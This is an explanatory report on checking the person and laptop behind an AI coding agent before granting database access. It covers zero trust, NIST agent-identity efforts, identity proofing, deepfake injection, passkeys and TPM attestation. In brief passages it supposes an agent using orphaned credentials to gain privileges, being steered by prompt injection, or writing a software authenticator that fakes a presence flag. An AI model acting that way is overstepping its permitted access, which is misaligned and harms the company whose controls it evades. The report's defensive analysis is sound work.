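# Verifying the person and device behind an AI agent before granting access

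## The access decision and who takes part in it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to act on someone's behalf by running commands, editing files and calling other systems over a network. Many of those systems hold something worth protecting, so they must decide for each request what the agent may do. One way to decide is to verify the person and device behind the agent. The system gathers evidence about the person whose authority the agent uses and the machine the agent runs on, then handles the request according to whether that evidence is good, poor or absent.

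Suppose a developer at a software company has a coding agent running on a laptop. Customers complain that their invoices load slowly, so the developer tells the agent to find out why. After reading some code, the agent asks for a credential to the production database, which holds customers' records. The database, or whatever guards it, must then make an access decision. It can allow the request, allow less (such as a fifteen-minute, read-only credential for one table), ask for more proof (such as a touch on the developer's security key), or refuse. At first it has only a short message from the network, and a thief in another country who has the developer's password could send the same message.

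### The five parties

The **operator** is the person who starts or directs the agent, here the developer. When operators show that they know a password or control a key, a service infers that the account holder has probably returned. A login does not show what the operator told the agent to do, let alone whether they would agree to this particular query.

The **device** is the laptop. Many recent laptops contain a chip that holds keys and signs statements about the machine. A service can use these statements as evidence of which machine it is dealing with and sometimes of what software the machine started. They provide little evidence of what has happened since then, and none of who is using the laptop.

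The **agent program** wraps the model, holds the instructions and tools, and sends the requests. It can announce a name and version, but any other program can send the same text. Identifying it is especially hard on a laptop, where it usually runs under the developer's own user account and its commands look the same to the database as the developer's. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that an agent with local account access can impersonate the user and act with the user's broad permissions.

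The **AI model** chooses the next action, often running in a vendor's data centre rather than on the laptop. Developers publish "model cards" that describe a model's training and intended use. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that a card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one it describes. Even such a guarantee would not prove what the model will do next, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input.

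The **service** is the system that the agent asks for access (standards documents call it the relying party). It can prove its name with the kind of certificate that web browsers check, and the agent's side should require this because a fake database front end could steal credentials. The service has no comparable way to prove how it will later use the evidence it collects about the developer.

### Keys, and secrets that anyone can use

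Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. The company authenticates the developer at login, and authorises them through a rule that developers on the billing team may read the invoices table. People confuse the two because a human login often leads straight to a fixed set of permissions. The difference is clearer with an agent, because the service may authenticate the operator, the laptop and the program separately and still have to work out whose permissions apply.

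Most of the stronger evidence about people and devices rests on public-key signatures. The laptop's chip, or a security key, generates two mathematically linked keys. The private key stays inside. The public key goes to the service at registration. At a later login the exchange runs like this:

1. The service sends a fresh random number, *c*.
2. The chip computes a signature, *s* = Sign(private key, *c*), and returns it.
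3. The service runs Verify(public key, *c*, *s*) and accepts only if the check succeeds.

Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public key or from old signatures, and because *c* is new each time, an attacker can't reuse a recorded exchange. A valid response shows only that something able to use the private key answered just now. The service needs separate evidence to link that key to a named person, typically from registration, and to confirm that the program that requested the signature was the one the developer intended.

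A bearer secret is a password, key or token that works for whoever holds it, from any machine. The usual example is the API keys that programs use to call online services. NIST says such keys "do not prove identity", and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, which coding agents read as part of their ordinary work. Even so, 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right, according to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite.

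A partial fix is to bind the token to a key. In the Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession standard, the token contains a fingerprint of a public key, and each request must carry a new signature, made with the matching private key, that covers the request's address and time. A thief who finds the token in a log file cannot use it without the private key. Malware on the developer's laptop, however, may be able to get signatures from the agent's key. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, so the advice on this part of the problem is fairly settled, even if practice is not.

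### Deciding and enforcing

The component that decides on a request, called the policy decision point, is often separate from the one that carries out the decision, called the policy enforcement point. In the laptop example, the enforcement point might be a credential broker, a program that stands in front of the database and issues short-lived passwords. The broker receives the agent's request along with a login token and perhaps a signed statement about the laptop. It passes these to the decision point, which compares them with the company's rules and returns an answer. Depending on the answer, the broker issues the credential, issues one with less access, asks the developer for something more, or refuses the request.

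This split lets a company write its rules once and apply them in front of many services. But even correct rules don't protect a service if the agent can bypass them. Suppose a forgotten script on the laptop contains an old administrator password that still works. The agent can use it to reach the database directly, without any check against the rules. NIST lists this among the risks particular to agents, which may find orphaned credentials while pursuing a goal and use them to gain privileges. The enforcement point should also not run on the laptop under the developer's account, because the agent might be able to edit it there.

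### From the office network to the user and the laptop

For years, companies based access decisions largely on location. A firewall surrounded the office network, and a computer inside it could reach internal systems that a computer outside could not. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) describes why Google was giving this up. Attackers who got through the firewall had fairly easy access to everything behind it, and mobile and cloud computing were making the boundary harder to maintain. Google began removing the privileged network and moving its internal applications onto the open internet.

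Evidence about the user and the device replaced location as the basis for access. In a 2016 follow-up, also titled *BeyondCorp*, Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues explained that Google treated every network as untrusted, including its own, and granted tiers of access according to the device, its state and the user associated with it. A developer with a well-maintained company laptop therefore gets the same access in a café as at their desk, while someone who plugs an unknown machine into an office socket gets little or none. This is the best-known early version of what the industry now calls zero trust, and it gave the idea of checking the person and the laptop before granting access its modern form.

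AI agents don't fit the BeyondCorp model well. In *Beyond Zero*, Google's proposal for a successor, Valente and Zalewski (2026) say they think three of BeyondCorp's assumptions no longer hold: that whoever seeks access is human, that actions happen at human speed, and that the application is the right boundary for trust.

The first of these matters most for the laptop example. The coding agent's request correctly passes a BeyondCorp-style check because it comes from the developer's account and the developer's laptop. In 2014 a company could infer from this that the developer had probably made the request. That inference is no longer safe when an agent can use the same account and laptop. An agent's speed also makes a mistake more harmful. A person reading through the customer table by hand needs days, so someone reviewing the logs has a chance to notice, but an agent can copy the table before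 anyone opens the logs.

Valente and Zalewski illustrate the problem at the application boundary with an invented internal agent called SalesGenie, which has permission to read sales reports but tries to open a highly sensitive planning document in Google Drive. The agent and the person who prompted it both have valid identities and certificates from an authorised machine, so the older check lets the request through. The example is fair, but the weakness is not specific to agents. A salesperson looking for the same document would have passed the same check, and Valente and Zalewski acknowledge that the amount of sensitive data within reach of applications was growing quickly before agents arrived. Agents make this existing lack of precision more harmful. The proposed design keeps the evidence about user and device and adds more.

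### Where the agent runs and where the operator is

How much a service can learn about the person and the device depends on which of three settings applies.

**The agent runs on the operator's laptop.** Evidence about the laptop is therefore evidence about the computer running the agent, and if the service requires a person to touch a security key, the operator is probably nearby to do it. NIST notes that local agents are hard for a company to track in a central register and encourage people to store long-lived credentials in local files. It still expects local agents to remain in use, since many developers prefer to work that way.

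**The agent runs in the cloud and the operator is elsewhere.** The developer types an instruction on the laptop, and an agent in a data centre carries it out. A signed statement that the laptop has an encrypted disk and current updates is relevant to whether the instruction came from the developer, but it has no bearing on the server that will hold the database credential. That server needs its own evidence, which cloud providers are well placed to supply using security chips and isolated environments. Something must then link the laptop to the server, or the database could grant access to a trustworthy server without establishing whose instructions it is following.

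**The agent runs unattended.** A timer or an alert starts it at three in the morning, and it looks for slow queries while the developer sleeps, so no one is there to touch a key. The service has few options besides relying on permission that a human gave earlier or holding the request until someone wakes up.

An agent can move from one setting to another without any visible change. If a developer goes to lunch and leaves the laptop unlocked with the agent still working, the device evidence is the same at one o'clock as it was at noon, but the agent is now effectively unattended.

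### The question

The question is which facts about the person and the device should count in an access decision, how much, and for which actions.

Bayes' rule gives a precise measure of how strongly a piece of evidence *E* supports a request. It multiplies the odds that the request is legitimate by P(*E* | legitimate) / P(*E* | illegitimate). Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 98% of the developer's genuine requests arrive with a valid signature from the company laptop, and that a thief with a stolen password can produce one 1% of the time. A valid signature then multiplies the odds by 98. In a prompt injection attack, however, instructions hidden in material the agent reads steer it away from what its operator wants. The bad request also comes from the right laptop, so the signature is present 98% of the time whether or not the request is legitimate, and the factor is 1. How strong a form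 of proof is therefore depends on the danger it is meant to guard against.

How much harm a wrong access decision could do depends on the requested action. A service can tolerate a good deal of doubt before letting an agent read a list of product names, but very little before letting it export or delete the customer table.

People usually ask simply whether the developer and the laptop are trustworthy. That word covers identity, security and intent, and a developer and laptop can easily pass on one and fail on another. The real developer may be working on an infected laptop, a thief may be using a clean one, or the right person on a well-kept machine may plan to take the customer list to a competitor. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) argues that the identity systems now being built for agents on the web will show a site who is requesting access, but not whether to grant it. The standards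 community has begun to ask something similar. Identifying agents was a recurring theme at a November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force. After that meeting, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) revisited why anyone wants to identify agents and what follows for the people behind them.

### NIST's attempt to settle it

The most prominent official effort in the United States comes from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds worked examples of security designs with commercial products. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), was published in February 2026. It describes a possible project and was open for comment until 2 April. Much of it consists of questions, two of which bear directly on the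 laptop example. The first is whether agent identities should "be tied to specific hardware, software, or organizational boundaries", and how anyone would enforce that. The second is how an organisation can bind an agent's identity to a human's, so that a person can approve what the agent does and answer for it later.

Booth and colleagues propose six standards as a starting point. They cover how agents connect to tools, how services issue tokens, how running programs obtain identities, and how organisations manage accounts and permissions. None of the six is primarily for reporting the condition of a laptop, which is a curious gap given the question about hardware.

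The project deliberately keeps its scope narrow. It concentrates on enterprises, which have more control over their agents and can see more of what they do. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources and defers public-facing and individual agents to possible later rounds. The scope therefore covers the developer with a company laptop but not a shopper's personal agent, and it may well exclude a freelancer with their own laptop. Yet NIST itself considers consumer settings the harder problem, because businesses there have little or no control over an agent's identity and may struggle to tell the agent from a human.

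More than 600 formal responses came in, according to the count accompanying *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session scheduled for November. One of them, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents*, would tie every agent to a verifiably real and unique human without revealing anything else about that person. The identity company SpruceID asked for authorisation policies to be cryptographically signed documents that different systems can check independently. An agent that needs more permissions would have to ask a human approver or another authorised agent. In the laptop example, the tie to a human would mean that somebody can be held to account, and the database could check the signed policy itself to see what the agent may do.

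NIST has since published two blog posts, the August one on bad habits in current deployments and, in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In mid-November the page for the NCCoE's project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gave the status as "Soliciting Comments". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a September executive order told federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The centre has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. It has yet to publish the draft project description, or the practice guide that is meant to follow with a working example from the NCCoE's laboratories. In April Otsuka and colleagues classed the concept paper as "directional", sound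 in outline but without guidance that anyone could implement, and seven months later NIST still had no finished design for companies to copy.

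## What it means to verify the human

NIST already has detailed, final rules for checking people, but not for checking agents. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) explain how a service can connect an account to a person and how that person should log in afterwards. They distinguish several things that "verified user" can mean. In the laptop example, saying that the database's user is verified could mean any of five things.

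| Claim | What supports it | How it can still be false |
|---|---|---|
| A real person is behind the account | A liveness check, or a meeting in person | Someone feeds a deepfake into the video stream |
| It is this named person | Identity proofing | A forger puts their own photo on someone else's licence |
| The same person has returned | A login with a passkey or other credential | A thief has copied the logged-in session |
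| A person is present now | A touch on a security key | Software imitates a security key and reports a touch |
| The person means well | No check of identity or presence | Honest and dishonest people pass the same checks |

Any of these can be true when others are not. NIST allows pseudonymous accounts, so a service can be nearly certain that the same person has returned without knowing who that person is. An agent working at three in the morning with nobody present may belong to a developer whose passport the company inspected by hand.

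### Identity proofing, step by step

Identity proofing happens once, and online it usually happens through a camera. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a typical case. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks some users to prove who they are when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks. A contractor called Persona runs the procedure, which typically takes under five minutes. Anthropic describes the user's side of it, and the software behind such checks generally works like this:

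1. The user photographs a physical, government-issued photo ID, such as a passport or driver's licence, and software looks for signs of forgery. Anthropic accepts no photocopies, screenshots, student cards or mobile driver's licences.
2. The user may also have to take a live selfie. A liveness check looks for signs that the camera is pointing at a living face and not at a printed photo, a screen or a mask.
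3. Face-matching software compares the selfie with the portrait on the ID and accepts the pair if they are similar enough.
4. The service records the result against the account, which from then on counts as belonging to the person named on the ID.

These steps stop different kinds of fraud. If a thief uses the developer's stolen driver's licence, the document is genuine, so only the liveness check and the face match can stop the thief. If a forger prints a licence with the developer's name and the forger's own photo, the forger's selfie will match the portrait however good the selfie check is, so the provider has to detect that the licence is fake. NIST also requires the provider to check details such as the name and ID number against the issuer's records or another reliable source. That check catches invented people, but this forger used the developer's real details, so it will miss the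 forger unless the provider also compares the portrait with the one on file.

The link between a developer's verified identity and their account is easy to get wrong. If only a password protects the account, anyone who guesses it gets control of a verified account. Under NIST's rules, a provider that doesn't register a login credential in the same protected session as the identity check must confirm that the same person has returned before registering one later. It can do this with a one-time code from the earlier session or a biometric comparison. The provider also sends a notice to an address it has validated, so that someone who has been impersonated can object.

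Verifying a person's identity does not show that they mean well. Anthropic's help page has a section titled "Why did my account get banned after verification?", and the reasons it lists include repeated violations of the usage policy. NIST's guidelines do not cover whether a person is suitable for a service. Proofing probably does affect the conduct of people who used their own passport, since they have more to lose and will find it harder to come back after a ban, but it does not deter people who used someone else's.

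### NIST's three levels of proofing

NIST grades identity proofing by identity assurance level (IAL), which depends partly on the quality of the evidence. "Fair" evidence includes a phone account whose issuer followed some procedure to confirm the customer's identity. "Strong" evidence has a portrait or other biometric and comes from an issuer under public oversight. An ordinary driver's licence fits this description. "Superior" evidence also has the issuer's digital signature, and the issuer must have enrolled the person during an attended session.

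| Level | Evidence required | How applicants show it is theirs | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One item, fair or better | One method, such as a code sent to a validated address, a small bank deposit, a login to a related account or a face comparison | Online or in person, with or without staff |
| IAL2 | One fair and one strong, two strong, or one superior | The same kinds of method under tighter rules, and online for every item of evidence | Online or in person, with or without staff |
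| IAL3 | Same as IAL2 | A face or other biometric comparison, and the provider keeps a biometric sample | In person, or at the provider's own kiosk with staff watching by video |

At every identity assurance level (IAL), the provider must check a government identifier, such as a passport or Social Security number, against a reliable source. It may not verify applicants by quizzing them about their past. IAL2 doesn't require automated face recognition, so a provider can mail a code to the applicant's home instead. This is slow for honest applicants, but much slower for anyone trying to open a thousand accounts. NIST admits that a family member could intercept the letter.

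Anthropic doesn't name a NIST level on its help page. On evidence alone, one driver's licence would be enough for IAL1 but not for IAL2. A passport could be better evidence, but NIST counts it as strong at most unless the signature on its chip's data is checked, and an ordinary photograph doesn't capture that data. By this standard, Anthropic's refusal of mobile driver's licences is a little odd, because they can carry an issuer's signature that a computer can verify. But Anthropic may want one procedure that works in most countries, and a photograph of a phone screen would be poor evidence.

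### How often fakes get through

The best public measurements come from the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, in which the US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial systems at a facility in Maryland. The department tested document checks, face matching and liveness checks separately. It published the results without vendors' names, though several vendors have since identified themselves.

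Document checking did worst. Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* reports that seven systems examined phone photographs of more than 2,000 genuine IDs from 23 states and Washington, D.C., along with thousands of fakes. Microblink had the best overall result, so it has reason to promote the test, but Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports much the same results. Five of the seven systems accepted too many forgeries, even though the limit was a lenient 10%, by Microblink's account. NIST's rules also let a document checker accept up to one forgery in ten.

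Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* gives exact figures for two of the vendors. Microblink's system accepted 0.88% of the fakes and rejected 3.15% of the genuine IDs. Incode's rejected only 0.6% of genuine IDs but accepted 13.79% of fakes. Bayes' rule shows what a pass is worth in each case. For Microblink's system, a pass multiplies the odds that an ID is genuine by

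P(pass | genuine) / P(pass | forged) = 0.9685 / 0.0088 ≈ 110.

Incode's system accepts genuine IDs at about 7 times the rate it accepts fakes. For one anonymous system, this factor is below 0.3, because it rejected more than 97% of genuine IDs and accepted more than 10% of fakes. An ID that passed its check was more likely to be a forgery than it had been before the check.

Retries give a forger a better chance of getting through. Anthropic gives people several attempts, which is sensible because most failures come from things like bad lighting. Suppose a forger gets three attempts with three different fakes and the results are independent. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − *p*)³, where *p* is the chance for a single fake. That comes to about 2.6% at Microblink's rate and 36% at Incode's. The rally's results don't show where Persona's system would fall in this range.

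Face matching performs better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* describes a test of 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers and three phone models. One vendor, Paravision, reported 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons between different people. But most of those comparisons paired strangers at random, while a thief can choose to steal the ID of someone similar. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) compared people with similar demographics, the median system made about 11 times as many false matches, and only seven of the 16 kept them to an acceptable rate.

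The department tested six "active" liveness systems, which handled the whole capture process with live users, and 12 "passive" ones, which judged images already captured. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three active systems and only one passive system met the limit on accepted attacks. Identy.io's active system accepted no attacks but rejected 6% of genuine users.

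Rejections of genuine users depend heavily on conditions such as lighting. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive systems on images of 634 paid volunteers, captured with three phones. Vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users. Seven of the nine stayed under 3% on every phone in office light, four did when volunteers used an automatic selfie app without help from staff, and only one did in near darkness. One system that rejected nobody in office light rejected 66% of iPhone users in the dark. The study measured only rejections of genuine users, so it doesn't show whether attacks also become easier in the dark. But these rejections put pressure on services to allow retries or loosen their settings, and both help attackers.

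### Deepfakes that bypass the camera

In the rally's liveness tests, attackers presented something to a camera. An injection attack bypasses the camera by using software on the attacker's device that acts as a webcam and feeds the proofing app any video the attacker chooses, so there is no paper edge or screen glare to detect. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) calls injection the fast-growing threat and says that checking images after capture is no longer enough. Identy.io sells protection against injection, but the technical point is correct. The rally's published figures don't give a success rate for this attack.

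*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) explains how an injected deepfake can pass both of the checks a proofing system uses to accept an applicant. The face match compares the portrait on the applicant's document with the video, and the liveness check examines how the face in the video moves. An attacker who holds a document with the victim's portrait uses a generator to produce live video of the victim's face making the attacker's movements. The video passes the face match because the fake face looks like the portrait, and it passes the liveness check because the face blinks or turns when prompted. Since one good generator defeats both checks, together they give much less protection than you would expect from their separate error rates.

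Criminals already use AI to forge identity documents. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, describes a seller who pleaded guilty after supplying more than 10,000 AI-generated documents worldwide. It also cites 2024 alerts from the FBI and the US Treasury's financial crimes unit about criminals who used generative AI to fake driver's licences and other IDs for bank fraud. These cases show that forgeries are cheap and available, but they don't show how often the forgeries work.

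NIST requires providers to look for virtual cameras, device emulators and jailbroken phones, and to examine all submitted media for signs of tampering. It recommends, but doesn't require, signed evidence that a real camera sensor or a known device produced the images. In video interviews, staff must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object between the camera and their face, to try to disrupt any face swap. NIST acknowledges that live capture and liveness checks can't stop every attack of this kind.

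Some of these defences will probably become less effective. Visual flaws in deepfakes get harder to spot with each generation of image models, and the guidelines date from July 2025. Checking the issuer's signature on a passport chip doesn't depend on how realistic a forgery looks, because a forger would need the issuing government's private key. The signature shows only that the document is genuine, so the provider still has to match it to the applicant's face. Using a camera that the provider owns and guards, as at IAL3, makes it harder to inject video.

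### What a passkey login shows

Once proofing is over, the service needs to recognise the same person later. A passkey does this with the same challenge and signature exchange as the laptop's chip, plus two additions: the website's address and a record of what the person did. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the web standard behind passkeys, calls whatever holds the private key an authenticator. It may be a USB security key, a chip in the laptop or a password manager. A login goes like this:

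1. The website sends a fresh random challenge.
2. The browser writes the challenge and the page's true address into a record, *C*, and passes a fingerprint of that record, *H*(*C*), to the authenticator.
3. The authenticator finds the private key registered for that website and asks the person for a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint.
4. It returns the signature *s* = Sign(private key, *A* ‖ *H*(*C*)). The symbol ‖ means "joined to", and *A* holds a fingerprint of the website's name, a counter and a set of yes-or-no flags.
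5. The website checks the signature, the challenge, the address and the flags.

A passkey defeats phishing because it is tied to a website's address. Suppose an email lures the developer to a perfect copy of the company's login page at a slightly different address. A password typed there goes to the attacker, who can use it on the real page. With a passkey, the browser reports the false address, the authenticator has no key for it, and the attacker gets nothing to use on the real page. A passkey usually works for only one website, but the 2026 version of the standard lets a company use one across a limited set of related domains, as PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* explains.

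Two of the flags describe the person, and services often confuse them. The user presence flag means that somebody interacted with the authenticator, typically by touching it, which anybody can do. The user verification flag means that the authenticator also checked a PIN, a password or a biometric such as a fingerprint. The check happens inside the authenticator, which reports to the website only that the check succeeded. W3C notes that this doesn't give the website a concrete identification of the user. It shows that the same "user" passed the check this time and last time, and several people who share an authenticator count as one user.

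A passkey login supports the claim that the same person has returned and, if the presence flag is set, that a person is there now. Establishing that person's name still requires identity proofing.

### Copyable passkeys and hardware keys

A third flag shows the website whether the authenticator allows copies of the passkey. The authenticator sets this flag when it creates the passkey, and the setting can't change later. Copyable passkeys usually sync through a cloud account, so a user who loses a phone can still recover them. But the private key is then only as safe as the cloud account, and the passkey gives a service little evidence about which machine is in use. A key that can't leave its hardware gives better evidence, though a USB key doesn't identify the laptop, because the developer can plug it into any laptop.

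NIST grades logins separately, by authentication assurance level (AAL). AAL1 needs only one factor, such as a password. AAL2 needs two different factors, and NIST requires services at this level to offer a phishing-resistant option. AAL3, as the login company WWPass summarises it, requires a phishing-resistant authenticator, a private key that nobody can export and an explicit act by the user. Copyable passkeys can therefore reach AAL2 but not AAL3, a division that Corbado, another login company, also describes. The AAL is independent of the level of identity proofing, so a whistleblower could log in at AAL3 to an account with no proofing.

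Flags are just bits in a message, so a program can set the presence flag with no human present. W3C allows authenticators made entirely of software, and these can also create key pairs and sign challenges. A capable coding agent could write one. A service can therefore rely on the presence flag only if it knows what kind of authenticator set it.

Security keys can prove this at registration, through a process called attestation:

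1. During manufacture, the maker installs a special attestation private key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Makers commonly use the same attestation key for a large batch of devices, so that it identifies the model without identifying the individual device.
2. When the developer registers the security key with a website, the device generates a new key pair for that site and uses the attestation key to sign the new public key.
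3. The website checks the signature and traces the certificate back to a maker it trusts. It can then look up the model and find out whether its keys can leave the hardware.

The website checks the attestation once and stores the result. Later logins use a key pair created for that site. Since the private key can't leave the device, a valid signature shows that the same model of hardware is still in use. Some authenticators instead offer "self attestation", in which the new key signs its own attestation, but this doesn't prove what model the device is. Attestation also can't show who bought the device, so OpenAI's programme for security researchers requires both an ID check and a hardware-backed passkey, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes.

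### Four hard cases

Suppose the developer went through identity proofing at IAL2 and logged in this morning with a hardware key. After a login, a website normally gives the browser a cookie that keeps the user logged in. Malware on the laptop copies the cookie and sends it to a thief abroad. Unless the service has tied the cookie to a cryptographic key, it is a bearer secret, which anyone holding it can use, and the thief's requests arrive under the developer's verified name. The account still belongs to the developer, but someone else is now using it, and the service hasn't checked who is present since the morning. Requiring another touch of the hardware key before a large export would help, because the thief doesn't have that key. An agent working in the developer's open browser session raises the same problem without any theft.

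A presence check can also fail without anyone intending harm. Suppose a developer goes to lunch and leaves a security key in their laptop, as some keys are small enough to stay in the port permanently. The agent requests permission to read another table, and the laptop prompts for a touch. A colleague walking past assumes the machine is stuck and touches the key. The service receives a valid presence flag, although the person present wasn't the developer. Requiring a PIN or fingerprint would have stopped this colleague, but not one who knows the PIN, and in W3C's terms that colleague and the developer are the same user.

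Coercion is harder to detect because a coerced operator can pass every check legitimately. The operator is a real person, correctly identified, the same one who enrolled, and is physically touching the security key, but is acting under someone else's pressure. NIST requires identity-proofing providers to train staff who attend sessions to recognise signs of coercion, and staff at in-person sessions must have a discreet way to raise an alarm. Unattended proofing and later logins have no such observer, and a stronger credential won't help. A company can still limit what one person can do alone, for instance by requiring a second approver for a full export of the customer table.

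Lastly, the account may belong to an organisation rather than a person. NIST's proofing rules cover only people, and W3C notes that several people may use one account. Suppose the company's former head of engineering opened its account with an AI provider, showed a passport, passed the selfie check and has since left. The account may still be marked "verified" under the name of someone who now works at another firm. The provider should verify the company itself, require a separate login for each employee, and individually proof anyone who can use the riskier functions. It can then use its logs to identify the employee whose key started or approved an agent's work. The company must remove that key on the day the employee leaves.

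## What it means to attest a device

A login with a USB security key gives the database little evidence about the laptop. Device attestation is one way to get more. A chip in the laptop signs a statement about the laptop, and a verifier checks the signature and the statement's contents before the agent gets its credential.

When people call a laptop "attested", they may have any of four claims in mind:

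- A particular private key lives in hardware, and nobody can copy it out.
- This is a known device, such as the laptop that the company bought and gave to the developer.
- The device started known software, from its firmware up to its operating system.
- The device is healthy now, with no malware running on it.

Current chips can give good evidence that a device has a hardware key, is known to the company and started known software. They give very little evidence that the device is healthy now, which is probably what most people take "attested" to mean. A device can have some of these properties without the others. A thief's new laptop has a hardware key and starts a genuine operating system, but the company has no record of it. The developer's laptop may be in the company's inventory and still start an operating system with a serious security hole. A laptop that starts cleanly can also pick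 up malware an hour later.

Companies also use "attestation" for a statement that involves no cryptography, such as a form in which a customer's security officer states that all the firm's laptops have encrypted disks. "Declaration" is a clearer name. A declaration can cover things that no chip measures, such as whether the firm collects laptops from people who leave, and it gives the recipient someone to hold responsible if it turns out to be false. But it describes a whole fleet, perhaps once a year, and the person who signs it doesn't check the developer's laptop before each request. An honest declaration can easily be wrong about one machine, and it doesn't identify which machine sent a request to the database.

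### Who produces the evidence and who checks it

Chip makers and operating system vendors each have their own names for the parts of this process. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force, sets out a common vocabulary. The laptop is the attester, which produces evidence, a set of claims about itself that is usually signed. A verifier checks the evidence against its rules and produces an attestation result, which may be a plain yes or no or a list of confirmed properties. The relying party, here the broker in front of the database, applies its own rules to the result to decide whether to grant access.

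The verifier needs help from an endorser and a reference value provider, and the same manufacturer often fills both roles. An endorser vouches that the chip protects its keys and signs correctly. A reference value provider publishes the measurements that a correct copy of the software should produce.

Evidence differs between vendors, so a broker that checked it directly would have to handle the firmware of every laptop model in the company. If a verifier checks the evidence instead, the broker only needs to check the verifier's signature. However, a carelessly run or compromised verifier can pass any machine.

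Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for the messages. In the passport model, the laptop sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a signed result back and shows that result to any service that asks. In the background-check model, the laptop sends its evidence to the broker, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for an answer. Reusing a passport saves time, but the result may be out of date. A background check is more current, but it may expose private details to the broker, and it fails if the verifier is offline.

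The part of the laptop that collects and signs the claims has to be isolated from the part that the claims describe. Otherwise malware could produce signed claims that falsely show the laptop is uncompromised.

Birkholz and colleagues describe the goal as learning whether a system is in a good state "for some value of 'good'". They also warn against treating a good state as enough to grant access. A company may want to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. It then needs evidence about the individual device, such as a public key that it recorded when it bought the laptop.

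### One attestation with a TPM

Most recent Windows and Linux laptops have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), either as a separate chip or as an equivalent function inside another chip. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, gives a full procedure for attesting a device with a TPM. The procedure is for routers and similar equipment, but its core works the same way on a laptop.

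The process starts when the developer presses the power button. Before each piece of start-up software runs the next one, it computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. It writes the hash in a log and sends it to the TPM, which folds it into a register *R*:

*R*(new) = *H*(*R*(old) ‖ *H*(next component))

Here *H* is the hash function. Until the next restart, software can only add inputs to this register and can't set it to a value of its choice. By the time a tampered boot loader runs, its hash is already in the register. To hide the tampering, the boot loader would have to find further inputs that bring *R* back to the expected value, which isn't feasible with a modern hash function. The TPM keeps several such registers for different kinds of software and settings.

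Later, when the agent wants a database credential, the verifier questions the laptop:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The TPM signs the nonce together with the register values. The signed package is called a quote, and the private key that signs it, the attestation key, never leaves the TPM.
3. The laptop returns the quote, the log and a certificate for the attestation key.
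4. The verifier follows the certificate chain up to a manufacturer that it trusts, and then checks the quote's signature and the nonce.
5. It recomputes the register values from the log. If they differ from the ones in the quote, someone may have altered the log.
6. It compares the hashes in the log with reference values for approved software.

The operating system passes the quote along but can't change it without invalidating the signature. This addresses what Fedorkow and colleagues call the "Lying Endpoint" problem, in which malware on a machine also stops the machine from reporting the malware.

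Attestation has some gaps. A TPM records only what other software sends it. Nothing runs early enough to measure the first piece of firmware, and if that piece is bad, every later measurement is doubtful. A mismatch with the reference values could mean an attack or a recent update. Fedorkow and colleagues give the example of a machine that starts from a removable drive, which some administrators would treat as a security violation and others as an authorised repair.

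The largest gap is that the procedure shows what the machine loaded when it started, not what has happened since. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture extension also measures programs as they launch, but Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checks of running software to other researchers. They also leave out sleep because routers don't usually sleep. Laptops do, and a developer who closes the lid every evening instead of shutting down may go three weeks without restarting.

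### Replayed and relayed evidence

A replay attack reuses old evidence. Suppose malware saves a quote from Monday, when the laptop was clean, and sends it again on Friday after installing a modified operating system. The verifier rejects the quote because it doesn't contain Friday's nonce.

A nonce shows that the TPM signed the quote recently, but the measurements in it may be much older. Birkholz and colleagues handle this by adding two intervals. If the attester reports how old its measurements were when it signed them, and the verifier believes the report, the verifier can require that

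(time of check − time nonce sent) + (time of signing − time of measurement) < limit.

The laptop that last restarted three weeks ago might return a quote in two seconds, but the measurements in it would be 21 days old. A service that checks only the nonce would treat this evidence as two seconds old.

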